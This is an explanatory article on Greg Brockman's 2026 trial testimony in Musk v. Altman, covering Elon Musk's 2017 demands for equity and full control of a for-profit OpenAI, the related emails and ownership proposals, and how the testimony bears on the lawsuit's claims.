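# Greg Brockman's testimony on Elon Musk's push for control of early OpenAI

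## The founders, the lawsuit and Brockman's place in the trial

Greg Brockman is a founder and the president of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 4 and 5 May 2026 he testified before a jury in Oakland, California, in *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit in which another founder, Elon Musk, accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Brockman told the jury that Musk had backed a for-profit OpenAI in 2017 on the condition that he have full control of it, and that the other founders refused. In this dispute, full control means the power to make company decisions that the other founders could not override.

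Both men stood to gain or lose a lot from the answer. Brockman was a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth close to $30 billion, and Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury found on 18 May that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing (the statute of limitations), and it did not rule on the merits. The verdict therefore did not settle whose account was right.

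### A charity meant to rival Google

Musk, Sam Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the case, summarised the early years in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She drew on documents whose existence neither side disputes, though at that stage a judge has to read the evidence in favour of the party opposing the motion, here Musk. The founders, she wrote, had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability over a very broad range of work. They set up OpenAI as a nonprofit that no private person was to profit from. Its founding certificate, which OpenAI (2025) quoted in its own motion, also committed it to "seek to" open-source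 its technology (publish it for anyone to use) "when applicable", and these two qualifications left room for later argument.

Musk, already chief executive of Tesla, co-chaired OpenAI with Altman and was one of its largest donors. Altman did not become its chief executive until 2019. In 2017, Brockman was chief technology officer and Sutskever, whom the founders had recruited from Google, was the leading scientist. Sutskever has since left OpenAI and was not a defendant.

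Shivon Zilis worked for Musk and carried messages between him and the others. Brockman and Sutskever called her "Proxy Elon" because Musk was so hard to reach, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. She is also the mother of four of Musk's children. Gonzalez Rogers's 2026 order describes her as an OpenAI board member in 2017, but this appears to be a mistake. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists her as a board member from March 2019 to March 2023, based on a complaint that Zilis had joined as a plaintiff.

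OpenAI announced at its launch that donors had committed $1 billion, but it received only about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, according to its motion. The main expense in developing AGI was "compute", the industry's word for computer processing time and capacity, and Brockman testified that the founders came to think they would need hundreds of millions of dollars, or billions. Musk's regular gifts were $5 million a quarter. Over an intense six weeks in August and September 2017, the four men discussed opening a for-profit subsidiary, combining OpenAI with Tesla, and selling a new cryptocurrency. They carried out none of these plans that year.

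Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, acknowledged to the jury in his opening statement that OpenAI clearly needed more money by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). The parties disagreed about what kind of company the founders could properly create to raise it and who would run that company.

### Ownership and control

A nonprofit has no owners. Donors get no share in return for their money, and the board has to spend any surplus on the organisation's stated purpose. A nonprofit can pay salaries, but it cannot sell investors a stake. A for-profit company can attract investors and staff by offering them equity, a share of ownership that entitles them to part of whatever the company turns out to be worth. A nonprofit may also own shares in a for-profit company and even control it.

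In 2017 the founders often used the term "b-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, the legal term for a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It may pay profits to its shareholders like any other company, but its directors must weigh the public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interest.

Owning a large part of a company is not quite the same thing as controlling it, and there are three usual routes to control:

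- **A majority of shares.** Shares normally carry votes, so whoever holds more than half of them can usually elect the directors.
- **A majority of board seats.** The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions. Founders can agree among themselves who appoints which directors, so a person with a minority of the shares may still command the board.
- **The post of chief executive.** The chief executive runs the company from day to day, but the board can overrule or dismiss whoever holds the job.

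A founder with 51% of the equity could still lack full control if the others had secured a board that this founder could not outvote, and a founder who owned much less might have full control. This matters for Brockman's testimony because a demand for more equity might only be a demand for more money, so it does not by itself establish a demand for control.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

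Musk resigned from OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018, saying he would continue to donate and advise. OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for another year, then on 11 March 2019 announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose investors and employees would receive a "capped return". Under the cap, investors and staff could take more than $250 billion before the remaining profits went to the nonprofit, according to testimony that the District Court cited in its 2026 order. OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company.

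Microsoft supplied much of the capital, investing $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. It also built supercomputers for OpenAI and obtained rights to sell products that used OpenAI's models.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept control of the company. Microsoft received about 27%. Brockman defended the result in court, saying that the Foundation's stake, which he valued at as much as $200 billion, made it one of the best-resourced charities in the world. Musk's lawsuit alleged that people whom donors had trusted to run a charity had moved its assets into a business and taken shares in it.

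### The claims that reached trial

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed the federal case on 5 August 2024. By November it had 26 claims and Microsoft was among the defendants. The judge dismissed about half of the claims and postponed the competition law claims. Musk then abandoned his contract claim, and on 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, the judge granted his request to drop the fraud claims. That left two claims, according to Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*.

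One claim was for breach of charitable trust, which alleged that OpenAI had used assets given for a charitable purpose for something else. To win, Musk first had to prove that his gifts had created such a trust. He said he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source. OpenAI replied that his gifts were for its general purposes and so created no trust, and that he had no right to sue because he had given through intermediaries. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument about intermediaries and left for trial the question of whether the gifts carried conditions.

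The other claim was unjust enrichment, meaning that someone gained at another's expense in a way the law should reverse. Microsoft faced a related claim that it had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. The judge let that claim go forward, citing an early 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. All the defendants denied wrongdoing.

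Musk had no written contract. At a hearing in early 2025, the judge asked why he had put in tens of millions of dollars without one, and his lawyer Marc Toberoff answered that his relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported. Each side therefore had to argue from emails, notes and recollections, which is why a quarrel from 2017 took up so much of a trial about a charity. If Musk had wanted a for-profit for himself, it is harder to believe that he had given on condition that OpenAI never become one. But someone could propose a new structure in 2017, fail to get it, and still hold the others to promises they had made in 2015.

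Gonzalez Rogers split the trial in two. An advisory jury, whose verdict guides the judge but does not bind her, would first hear the evidence on liability, and she alone would then hear argument on remedies. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, asked for five orders:

- that OpenAI honour its founding commitments to safety, open research and public benefit;
- that Altman leave the nonprofit's board, and that both he and Brockman lose their posts in the for-profit;
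- that the two men hand their equity and other personal gains to the charity;
- that Microsoft and others return their gains to it too;
- that OpenAI undo its conversion to a for-profit.

Musk filed this list on 7 April, less than three weeks before jury selection. OpenAI (2026) objected that both sides had spent weeks preparing jury instructions and witness lists for a different remedy, and that Musk had no standing to recover "unspecified" gains on the nonprofit's behalf.

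### What the dollar figures cover

Reports of how much Musk donated differ, but the figure of $38 million has the clearest basis. According to the District Court, it covers everything he gave from 2016 to September 2020, including $12.7 million of rent for OpenAI's offices, which leaves roughly $25 million in other gifts. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* dates the $38 million to between December 2015 and May 2017. Those dates may fit the quarterly gifts but cannot fit the rent. Press accounts of Musk's 2024 request for an injunction give $44 million for 2016 to 2020, and Fortune attributed to his lawyer a figure of about $45 million for the period up to 2018. It is unclear what makes up the extra $6 million or so.

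Musk's share of OpenAI's funding also depends on the period. In a January 2026 filing, he described his $38 million as 60% of early seed funding, RTÉ reported. It comes to a little under 30% of all the contributions OpenAI received up to 2020.

Musk sought up to $134 billion in disgorgement, an order to give up gains from wrongdoing, rather than compensation for his own losses. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026), a post on a legal blog, divides the claim into $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, for a total of $78.8 billion to $134.49 billion. Musk's expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, had credited him with 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value, according to the same blog's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI's attempt to exclude Musk's damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026). Musk originally claimed the money for himself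 and redirected it to the charity only in April.

The $150 billion figure has weaker support. Stempel, reporting for Reuters, attributed it to "a person involved in the case" and gave no breakdown. Musk's April filing doesn't include a sum. It adds Altman's and Brockman's personal gains, for which the January notice gave no amount, but nothing shows that those gains account for the additional $16 billion.

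### Two days on the witness stand

In a civil trial, the defendants' witnesses usually testify after the plaintiff has presented evidence, but the plaintiff may also call an opponent to the stand. Molo called Brockman on Monday 4 May, the week after Musk testified. Musk's team wanted to show that OpenAI's founders had manipulated their first benefactor into funding a money-making enterprise, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026). Brockman was useful for that because he had kept a private journal during the 2017 negotiations, and OpenAI had to hand over parts of it before trial.

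Molo first asked Brockman about his stake in the for-profit. Brockman agreed that he had paid nothing for it and that it was now worth close to $30 billion. Molo then turned to 2017 and the journal, the Bay Area news site Local News Matters reported. The jury therefore learned how rich Brockman had become before it heard his private notes.

Because Molo called Brockman so early, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy could question her own client at length afterwards and present the company's story to the jury in the middle of Musk's case. On Monday she asked Brockman about the founding, including the recruitment of Sutskever, in which Musk had claimed a central role and for which Brockman now claimed much of the credit. On Tuesday she moved to August and September 2017. Brockman's journal for those weeks ran to roughly a hundred typed pages, and he gave context for the lines Molo had picked out. He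 described Musk's demand for control in detail during this friendly questioning. Molo then questioned him again and returned to the $30 billion.

Wang (2026) wrote in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that the tables had turned between Monday, when Musk's lawyer presented Brockman as an admirer who depended on Musk, and Tuesday, when Brockman described a Musk who did not understand AI. *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk's case via Greg Brockman testimony* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) described him as "calm" and "credible". His composure probably owes something to the format, because Eddy chose the subjects and drew out a story OpenAI had told before the trial in *The truth Elon left out*, a post on its website in which the talks also end over full control.

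The order of witnesses also hurt OpenAI. Before the jury came in on Monday, OpenAI's lawyers asked to have Brockman testify about a text message that Musk had allegedly sent him on 25 April. Brockman had proposed that both sides drop their claims, and Musk had allegedly replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The defence called this a threat. Gonzalez Rogers excluded the message because OpenAI should have raised it while Musk was on the stand.

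## Brockman's sworn account of the 2017 negotiations

Brockman gave most of his account of the quarrel over control on Tuesday 5 May, when Eddy questioned him. He said he had never made Musk a commitment about OpenAI's corporate structure or heard anyone else make one, according to a CNBC story quoted at length in Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*.

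The second denial is weaker than it sounds, because Brockman can vouch for what he told Musk but not for what Altman told Musk when Brockman was out of the room. Musk said Altman was the one he had trusted.

### Unpaid work for Tesla

Brockman was worried about Musk before the talks began. OpenAI says that in early 2017 Musk asked for a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's self-driving program, and that Brockman, Sutskever, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy went. They worked on it for several months. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), in live notes on the trial for the technology site The Verge, quoted Brockman's explanation: "It was pretty clear this was not something we could say no to." He said he had worried about this sort of thing when he joined OpenAI.

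CNBC described the work as free. If so, OpenAI, a charity that Musk co-chaired, was paying its staff to improve a product of Tesla, the listed company he ran. OpenAI's lawyers could use this against Musk, who was accusing their clients of using a charity's resources for private business. The comparison is limited, because four people spent some months on Autopilot, whereas the for-profit that OpenAI set up in 2019 employed most of its staff from the outset. Musk was also paying many of OpenAI's bills. But the episode helps explain why Brockman might have feared giving Musk more power, since Musk could already get what he wanted as a donor and board member without any formal right to insist on it.

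Karpathy then left to run Autopilot. Brockman said that Musk came to him with "an apology and a confession" and told him that he had offered Karpathy the job and Karpathy had accepted. Musk had told the jury a week earlier that Karpathy was planning to leave OpenAI anyway. Brockman answered that neither man had told him so, which doesn't contradict Musk, because Karpathy could have decided to leave without telling his colleagues. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt had also confronted Musk with an email Musk had sent to an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, saying he had "no problem" with approaches to OpenAI's staff. Musk replied that it was "a free world", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

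Brockman also blamed Musk for layoffs. He said that Musk had demanded a list of employees and their contributions, and that OpenAI then let five to ten people go. He said this had a "significantly negative" effect on morale and made recruiting harder. It isn't clear when this happened, except that Musk was still involved. Brockman acknowledged that Musk's name had also helped with hiring by attracting some candidates, though it put off others because he had a reputation as "an extremely hard driver".

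The jury had early texts as well as Brockman's testimony, which matters because a witness who fell out with someone may remember the earlier years as worse than they were. In the texts, which Lopatto and Lawler copied out, Sutskever told Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them. Sutskever wrote, "I worry that our work environment can become very stressful," and added that it would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it". The texts show that at least one founder was uneasy about Musk's money and temper from the start, and that Brockman knew it.

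### The Dota win and the equal split

The negotiations came after an OpenAI program beat a top human player in August 2017 at Dota 2, a fast online battle game. Brockman said focusing on the game had been his idea. A colleague, Jakub Pachocki, trained the first version on 16 CPU cores, the processing units inside a computer's main chip. Each week the team doubled the number of cores, and the program became twice as good. Brockman said they kept expecting the improvement to stop, "but it never did".

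Growth of that kind soon becomes expensive, since ten doublings turn 16 cores into more than 16,000. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that the win convinced everyone at OpenAI that compute was the key resource and that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for it. Brockman said that Musk shared this view. The sums the founders were discussing then look small beside the $50 billion that Brockman told the court OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026, according to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026).

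Musk claimed he had given money on the understanding that OpenAI would be open source. According to CNBC, Brockman testified that open-sourcing was "not a topic of conversation" while Musk was there. But Brockman also testified that OpenAI decided not to open-source its Dota technology, partly because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was trying something similar with a different game and "had nothing" yet. The question therefore came up for at least that project. Brockman may have meant only that nobody discussed it with Musk, or that nobody discussed it as a general policy.

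The founders celebrated the win at Musk's "haunted mansion". That same month, Brockman said, Altman discussed splitting the equity equally among himself, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. It was the first proposal for a for-profit, and Musk rejected it. At the end of the meeting, according to Brockman, Musk told the others that they were great but that he could start another AI company the next day, saying "One tweet is all it takes."

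Brockman offered this as evidence of how Musk negotiated, but it was also a fair description of Musk's position. Musk had the money and the following to start again without the other three, who needed a backer, and an equal split did not account for that. The others were open to Musk owning more than they did. TechCrunch reported that they were willing to consider giving more equity to a founder who put in cash, and that Zilis counted more than 20 variations on the plan. At another point, Brockman and Sutskever proposed a bare majority for Musk.

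### The August meeting

The best-known part of the testimony concerns a meeting in late August 2017. Brockman said that by then Musk had made clear he wanted to lead the new company, and that Altman was the only other candidate. Both men therefore needed the support of Brockman and Sutskever.

Shortly before the meeting, Musk gave Tesla cars to people at OpenAI. Brockman told the jury that he saw the gift as buttering them up. Sutskever had a painting of a Tesla to give Musk in return. The meeting began well, but Musk became angry when it turned to the proposed company. He sat for several minutes without speaking and then said, "I decline." He got up and came quickly around the table. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk was going to hit me, OpenAI executive says at trial*. Instead, Musk took the painting and headed for the door,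 turning to ask when they would be leaving OpenAI. He also said that he would withhold new funding until they had settled the matter.

The news reports agree on that outline but not on all of the details:

| Detail | How the reports differ |
|---|---|
| The cars | Reuters: Musk gave them to some employees, in thanks for their work. TechCrunch: he gave a Model 3 to each of his co-founders. |
| The painting | Reuters: Sutskever painted it, and Musk picked it up. TechCrunch: Sutskever commissioned it, and Musk grabbed it. CNBC, in Slashdot: Musk tore it off the wall. |
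| What angered Musk | Reuters and CNBC: the division of equity. TechCrunch: the others' refusal to give him control. Piedmont Exedra: both. |
| When the donations stopped | Lopatto and Lawler: during the negotiations. Piedmont Exedra: in 2018. |

Only the last two rows matter much for the lawsuit. If Musk walked out over equity, the scene shows that he wanted a larger share, and evidence that he demanded control has to come from other conversations. If he walked out because the others had just refused him control, the scene is direct evidence for Brockman's main claim. Musk's quoted words, "I decline", fit an offer of equity better, since "decline" usually means turning down an offer. But an offer of shares usually comes with an understanding about who will be in charge, and Musk could have been turning down both. It is also unclear which offer the others had made.

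Musk's payments more likely stopped in 2017. PBS dates his gifts to between December 2015 and May 2017. If the last quarterly payment came in May, the next would have been due in August, around the time of the quarrel. Brockman said Musk stopped paying to pressure the others. That is Brockman's interpretation, although the remark about withholding funds supports it if Musk made it.

The walkout and the discussion of an equal split probably happened at two separate meetings. Both were in August and both ended with Musk refusing, but the equal-split discussion closed with the remark about a tweet, while the other meeting ended with Musk carrying off a painting. Altman figures in the equal-split discussion, whereas the reports place Musk, Brockman and Sutskever at the walkout and don't explicitly mention Altman being there. Brockman also recalled a discussion about Mars, which Reuters described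 as "particularly intense", and another about who would be chief executive. Either could have been part of the late-August meeting or happened on another day that summer or autumn.

Brockman gave this account nearly nine years later. People usually remember the gist of a frightening scene reliably, but are less reliable on who said what and in what order. Only Brockman could testify to his own fear, and the jury could believe he was afraid without believing that Musk meant to hit him. By Brockman's own account, Musk did not touch anyone. The other people in the room could confirm or deny the silence, the rush around the table and the painting, but their memories would not help much with exact wording. Brockman also had his journal from those weeks, which the lawsuit had made him reread. Rereading old notes can restore a memory, but it can also make a person more confident in a version he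 knows only from the notes.

Some of the variation in the table may come from reporters summarising a witness who was speaking quickly, rather than from Brockman's memory. Molo did not treat the scene as frightening. He mocked Brockman for complaining that Musk had been "mean" to him, and suggested that Musk, who had founded several companies, understood governance in a way that Brockman did not.

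### What Musk wanted the control for

Brockman testified that Musk gave several reasons for wanting control. One was that his business experience entitled him to a majority. Another was that he "needed $80 billion to create a city" on Mars. "In the end, he needed full control," Brockman added. Wang reported that Brockman also recalled a meeting at which Musk at first seemed open to Altman being chief executive but ended by saying that "people needed to know he was in charge". Brockman said Musk also disliked being without control and cited his experience with Zip2, the first company he founded, and SolarCity, the solar-panel company that Tesla bought in 2016.

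News stories often merged the Mars remark with the demand for control. Reuters wrote that Musk wanted full control "in part to help him raise $80 billion". The live notes record a narrower claim from Brockman, that Musk wanted unilateral control and also wanted a lot of equity because "he needed the money for Mars". Piedmont Exedra likewise connected Mars to the size of Musk's stake, which would help pay for a colony if OpenAI achieved AGI. This version makes more sense, because running a company doesn't entitle a chief executive to spend its money on his own Mars colony, but he can sell his shares or borrow against them.

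The size of Musk's stake would have made a large difference to that plan. Ignoring the shares that later investors would take, a 51% stake would be worth $80 billion once the company was worth about $157 billion. With a 25% stake, the company would have to reach $320 billion. In 2017 OpenAI was a small laboratory funded by donations, and it would have had to become one of the most valuable companies in the world to reach either valuation. It is now worth more than $850 billion, according to TechCentral.ie.

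Musk's ambition to build a city on Mars is documented outside Brockman's testimony. In January 2026, the board of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, agreed to award him 200 million shares with extra voting power if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people, Reuters reported from a company filing. This makes it easier to believe that Musk raised Mars in 2017, but it doesn't confirm the $80 billion figure or show that he linked it to OpenAI. The evidence for those two points so far is Brockman's testimony.

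Brockman told the story to challenge Musk's claim that OpenAI was about humanity and not about anyone's profit. Musk's supporters could answer that a city on Mars is not a personal luxury and that he regards it as something he is doing for humanity. That is a reasonable point about his character, but it helps his lawsuit less. The charity he said he had funded was for AI, and selling shares to build a city would have benefited a project of his own choosing.

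Brockman also said that Musk would decide for himself when to give up control. Their accounts differ most in substance here, because Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk over time as the company issued shares to others. According to TechCrunch, Musk wanted "unequivocal" control "at least at the start", so both men may have been describing the same offer of temporary control, though they disagree about what would have ended it. The others had some protection if selling shares to investors was bound to reduce Musk's power, but only his word if the decision was up to him.

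### Why the others refused

Brockman opposed giving Musk control mainly on principle, testifying that there should not be "one person with full and absolute control over OpenAI". He said that Musk had argued against Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, becoming the "Dictator of AGI", and that Brockman himself came to feel the same way about Musk. Equity also mattered, but control was the problem the negotiators could not solve. In an email shown to the jury, Brockman wrote that if OpenAI did achieve AGI, the talks would "turn out to have been the highest stakes conversation the world has seen".

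Brockman also objected to Musk in particular. "He did not and does not know AI," Brockman said, and the others doubted that Musk would put in the time to learn. Brockman said that Musk, when shown an early version of the software that would become ChatGPT, called it "stupid" and told the researchers that "kids on the internet" could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). He also said an engineer "almost left the field" after Musk's harsh comments on an early project. This was probably the same occasion, though this isn't stated in the reports.

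For Brockman, the ChatGPT story showed that Musk could see an important result and fail to recognise "that spark". The story is persuasive largely because of hindsight. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, years after the demonstration, and the program Musk saw may well have performed badly. Many people who knew the field were unimpressed by early language software. The complaint that Musk paid too little attention to OpenAI is more telling, since he relied on Zilis and another employee, Sam Teller, to speak for him. With full control, he would have had the final say over OpenAI even though its leaders had trouble getting him on the phone.

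Brockman's testimony seemed to shift the trial's focus from OpenAI's for-profit business to Musk's demand for control. Musk had argued that a promise to keep OpenAI a charity was broken, and he accused Brockman and Altman of taking the charity for themselves. By Brockman's account, the founders all agreed on creating a for-profit, Musk as willingly as anyone, and they split because he insisted on controlling it. In this version of events, Brockman and Altman kept OpenAI from coming under Musk's sole control.

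Brockman's account of Musk's push for control was a better story for OpenAI to tell a jury, and it doesn't require Brockman to have been selfless. He could have wanted to be rich and still have been right not to give Musk full control. But the lawsuit is about a somewhat different question, and a jury might accept everything Brockman said about Musk's ambitions and still find that the people who refused him went on to misuse the charity's assets. The account mainly undermines Musk's claim that he donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, unless the for-profit he had in mind in 2017 was a limited one meant to serve the charity.

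### The ultimatum and Musk's departure

After the others turned Musk down, Brockman said, he gave them an ultimatum. They could leave and start a for-profit of their own, or they could stay and accept the nonprofit as it was. They chose to stay. Musk still would not resume his donations unless they met three conditions, which Piedmont Exedra listed:

- Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each commit to staying at OpenAI for two years;
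- they would agree not to recruit its employees after leaving;
- Musk would get to appoint two more members of the nonprofit's board.

They did not agree to these terms, and the quarterly donations never resumed. But Musk kept paying until 2020 for the offices that OpenAI shared with Neuralink.

Both sides can use this part of the testimony. The demand for board seats supports Brockman, since it suggests that Musk wanted more power over OpenAI even when it was going to remain a charity. The other two conditions look like ordinary caution from a donor who had just watched his partners consider leaving. The ultimatum helps Musk, because he gave the others a choice between a for-profit elsewhere and a nonprofit at OpenAI, and they told him they would take the nonprofit. Brockman maintained that he never promised Musk that OpenAI would not create a for-profit subsidiary. Accepting an arrangement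 is not the same as promising never to change it, but a donor who heard that answer could reasonably have thought the matter was settled.

In November 2017, Brockman and Sutskever discussed removing Musk from the board so that they could go ahead without him. Musk's lawyers had emphasized Brockman's journal from that month, in which he wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. Brockman said he was writing about whether to vote Musk off the board, not about taking the charity's assets. Molo accused him of inventing this explanation for the trial. OpenAI's lawyer then read out two more sentences from the same entry, including "real decision is fire Elon". Lopatto (2026), who covered the exchange for The Verge, thought the reply was good and Molo's questioning was misleading.

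The two sentences do show that Brockman was thinking about removing Musk when he wrote the entry. They don't fully rebut Molo's point, because the reason for removing Musk was to clear the way for a for-profit. No one went through with the removal. The journal suggests that Brockman had moral doubts, and he also expected "a very nasty fight". Either would have been reason enough to hold back, and within three months Musk had left the board voluntarily.

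In the meantime, Brockman said, Musk did little to help OpenAI find other donors and eventually "gave up on OpenAI". This may be a little unfair, since Brockman also testified that Musk had told him about asking Bill Gates for a donation four times, and that Gates never visited the office. Those requests may have come before the quarrel, in which case Musk stopped helping with fundraising when he stopped giving money.

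When Musk resigned in February 2018, he told Brockman that OpenAI had "no hope" of success, a "zero percent chance". He said he would build a competitor inside Tesla, because having a counterweight to Google and DeepMind mattered most. Brockman said that Musk planned to keep the AGI work secret, since "the shareholders wouldn't like it". By this account, Musk still had the same purpose as when he helped found OpenAI, but meant to pursue it at a company where he was already chief executive. Brockman told the jury that Musk's departure felt like the "end of an era", and that he mostly felt relief.

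## Emails, call notes and ownership proposals from 2017

The founders argued about shares and board seats by email and text message in 2017, and many of those messages are now public. They confirm much of what Brockman told the jury about control nearly nine years later, though some also help Musk's case.

OpenAI selected much of this material and, as a defendant, had an incentive to choose documents that helped its case. OpenAI (2024) published emails and texts from the negotiations in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In January 2026, it added call notes and extracts from Brockman's journal in *The truth Elon left out*. Both posts also include OpenAI's account of conversations for which it shows no document.

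The trial partly made up for this, because both sides put exhibits into evidence. Field summarised them for The Verge in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* as the court released them. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the court case and OpenAI's posts. Where Field quotes an email that OpenAI had already published, the wording matches, so there is no sign that OpenAI altered the text.

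### Musk's doubts about the nonprofit

Musk questioned the nonprofit structure before OpenAI existed. On 20 November 2015 he wrote to Altman that the plan didn't "seem optimal" and that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American for-profit company. But in another email that month, Musk suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity under US tax law, with any surplus going into its cash reserves. Field lists this email, but OpenAI's 2024 post omits it. Musk seems to have been tentatively considering both structures, and he then helped to found the charity.

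A December 2016 email is stronger evidence. In it, Musk told associates at Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast and that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". He wrote this eight months before the Dota win, to people who had no part in the later negotiations.

In July 2017, Brockman and Sutskever talked to Musk about merging OpenAI with Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips. Brockman texted Zilis afterwards that the conversation had turned to OpenAI's structure. Musk had said that a nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July, Musk forwarded them a news article about China's AI plans and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit for research and hardware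 in 2018, and possibly become a government project later. After the Dota win on 11 August, Musk told the others that the win was the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

These messages confirm Brockman's testimony that Musk supported a for-profit. They also show that Brockman pushed for one at least as hard, and that he was the one who wrote "for-profit" in the July exchange.

OpenAI's immediate bills were still fairly small. Sutskever estimated on 12 July that increasing its graphics chips from 600 to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run them over the next year. Musk's gifts of $5 million a quarter would have just about covered that, but not salaries as well. Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI might eventually cost up to $10 billion, which donors seemed unlikely to provide. By August, he and Brockman wanted to start the new company with well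 over $100 million, because they feared a data centre alone would cost that much.

### The messages from August

Several details in Brockman's story are accurate. Musk did offer the others the "haunted mansion" he had just bought near San Francisco. He also offered Model 3 cars to Sutskever, Brockman and some of their colleagues, but in July, to thank them for their work. Brockman told the jury he saw the cars as an attempt to butter them up. The offer came weeks before the August meeting, which counts against this interpretation, but Musk made it in the same exchange in which he suggested changing course.

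In a June 2017 email about Karpathy's disputed move to Tesla, Musk wrote that he had hired him and that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me", but that it was necessary. The email casts some doubt on Musk's testimony that Karpathy was leaving anyway, though his OpenAI colleagues might have resented the hire even if that was true.

The exhibits also show when the quarterly donations stopped, which news reports of the trial disagreed about. In late August 2017, Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, told Musk that he had "held off" on the usual $5 million and asked whether to keep doing so. Musk said yes. Birchall had evidently held the money back before asking, and he gave no reason, so this exchange doesn't prove that Musk was using the donations as leverage. Musk's email of 20 September is much clearer evidence of that, because in it he refused further funding until the others made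 "a firm commitment to stay".

No published message from 2017 mentions Musk rushing around a table or Brockman expecting to be hit. The closest is an email of 20 September in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had not raised some concerns "because we were afraid to". They said they feared harming the relationship, being thought less of, or losing the two men as partners. A week earlier Musk had written to them that he had "a really good feeling about this", and on New Year's Day 2018 Brockman told Musk it was "an honor to work alongside you".

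The messages give a lot of support to Brockman's account of the demand for control, but none to his account of the physical threat. This lack of support is weak evidence against him, because people rarely email a man they depend on for money to say that he frightened them.

### How the shares would have voted

In August, Zilis sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. Brockman was fairly set on an equal split. Both men would accept Musk having more control if he gave the company more time, or less control if he gave it less, but they objected to more control for less time. They asked whether he required "absolute control", and whether the others could at least overrule him if they all disagreed. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad" agreement to spread power more widely after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the other founders in the meantime. "This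 is very annoying," Musk replied. "Please encourage them to go start a company."

Zilis worked for Musk and was writing to him privately, so her summary is better evidence of the dispute over control than Brockman's testimony. She gave her own view in a message to Birchall that month, also a trial exhibit, writing, "Elon wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely." Her summary also suggests that Brockman and Sutskever would have let Musk run the company for a few years if his control had a fixed end.

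On 4 September, Zilis texted Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the equity. That month, Brockman and Sutskever drew up an ownership table that gave Musk a share at the low end of that range, and Birchall forwarded a tidier version to Musk. The first column below shows the equal split that Brockman said Altman had discussed in August.

| Holder | Equal split | Brockman and Sutskever's proposal |
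|---|---|---|
| Musk | 25% | 51.20% |
| Altman | 25% | 11.01% |
| Brockman | 25% | 11.01% |
| Sutskever | 25% | 11.01% |
| Remainder, presumably for employees | 0% | 15.77% |
| Everyone except Musk | 75% | 48.80% |

If each share carried one vote, an equal split would have let any three founders outvote the fourth, and Musk would have needed two allies to win. Under the September proposal, he could have won even if the other founders and all the employees voted against him. His stake would have been more than four and a half times the size of Brockman's.

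Musk still objected to at least one of their drafts, answering "Guys, you are pushing too hard here" when Brockman sent him an ownership table to approve. It is unclear whether this was the same table. The exchange also covered how much each founder would invest, and Brockman suggested that Sutskever could put in more than $2.5 million if he borrowed from the other two. So in 2017 the founders expected to pay for at least part of their equity.

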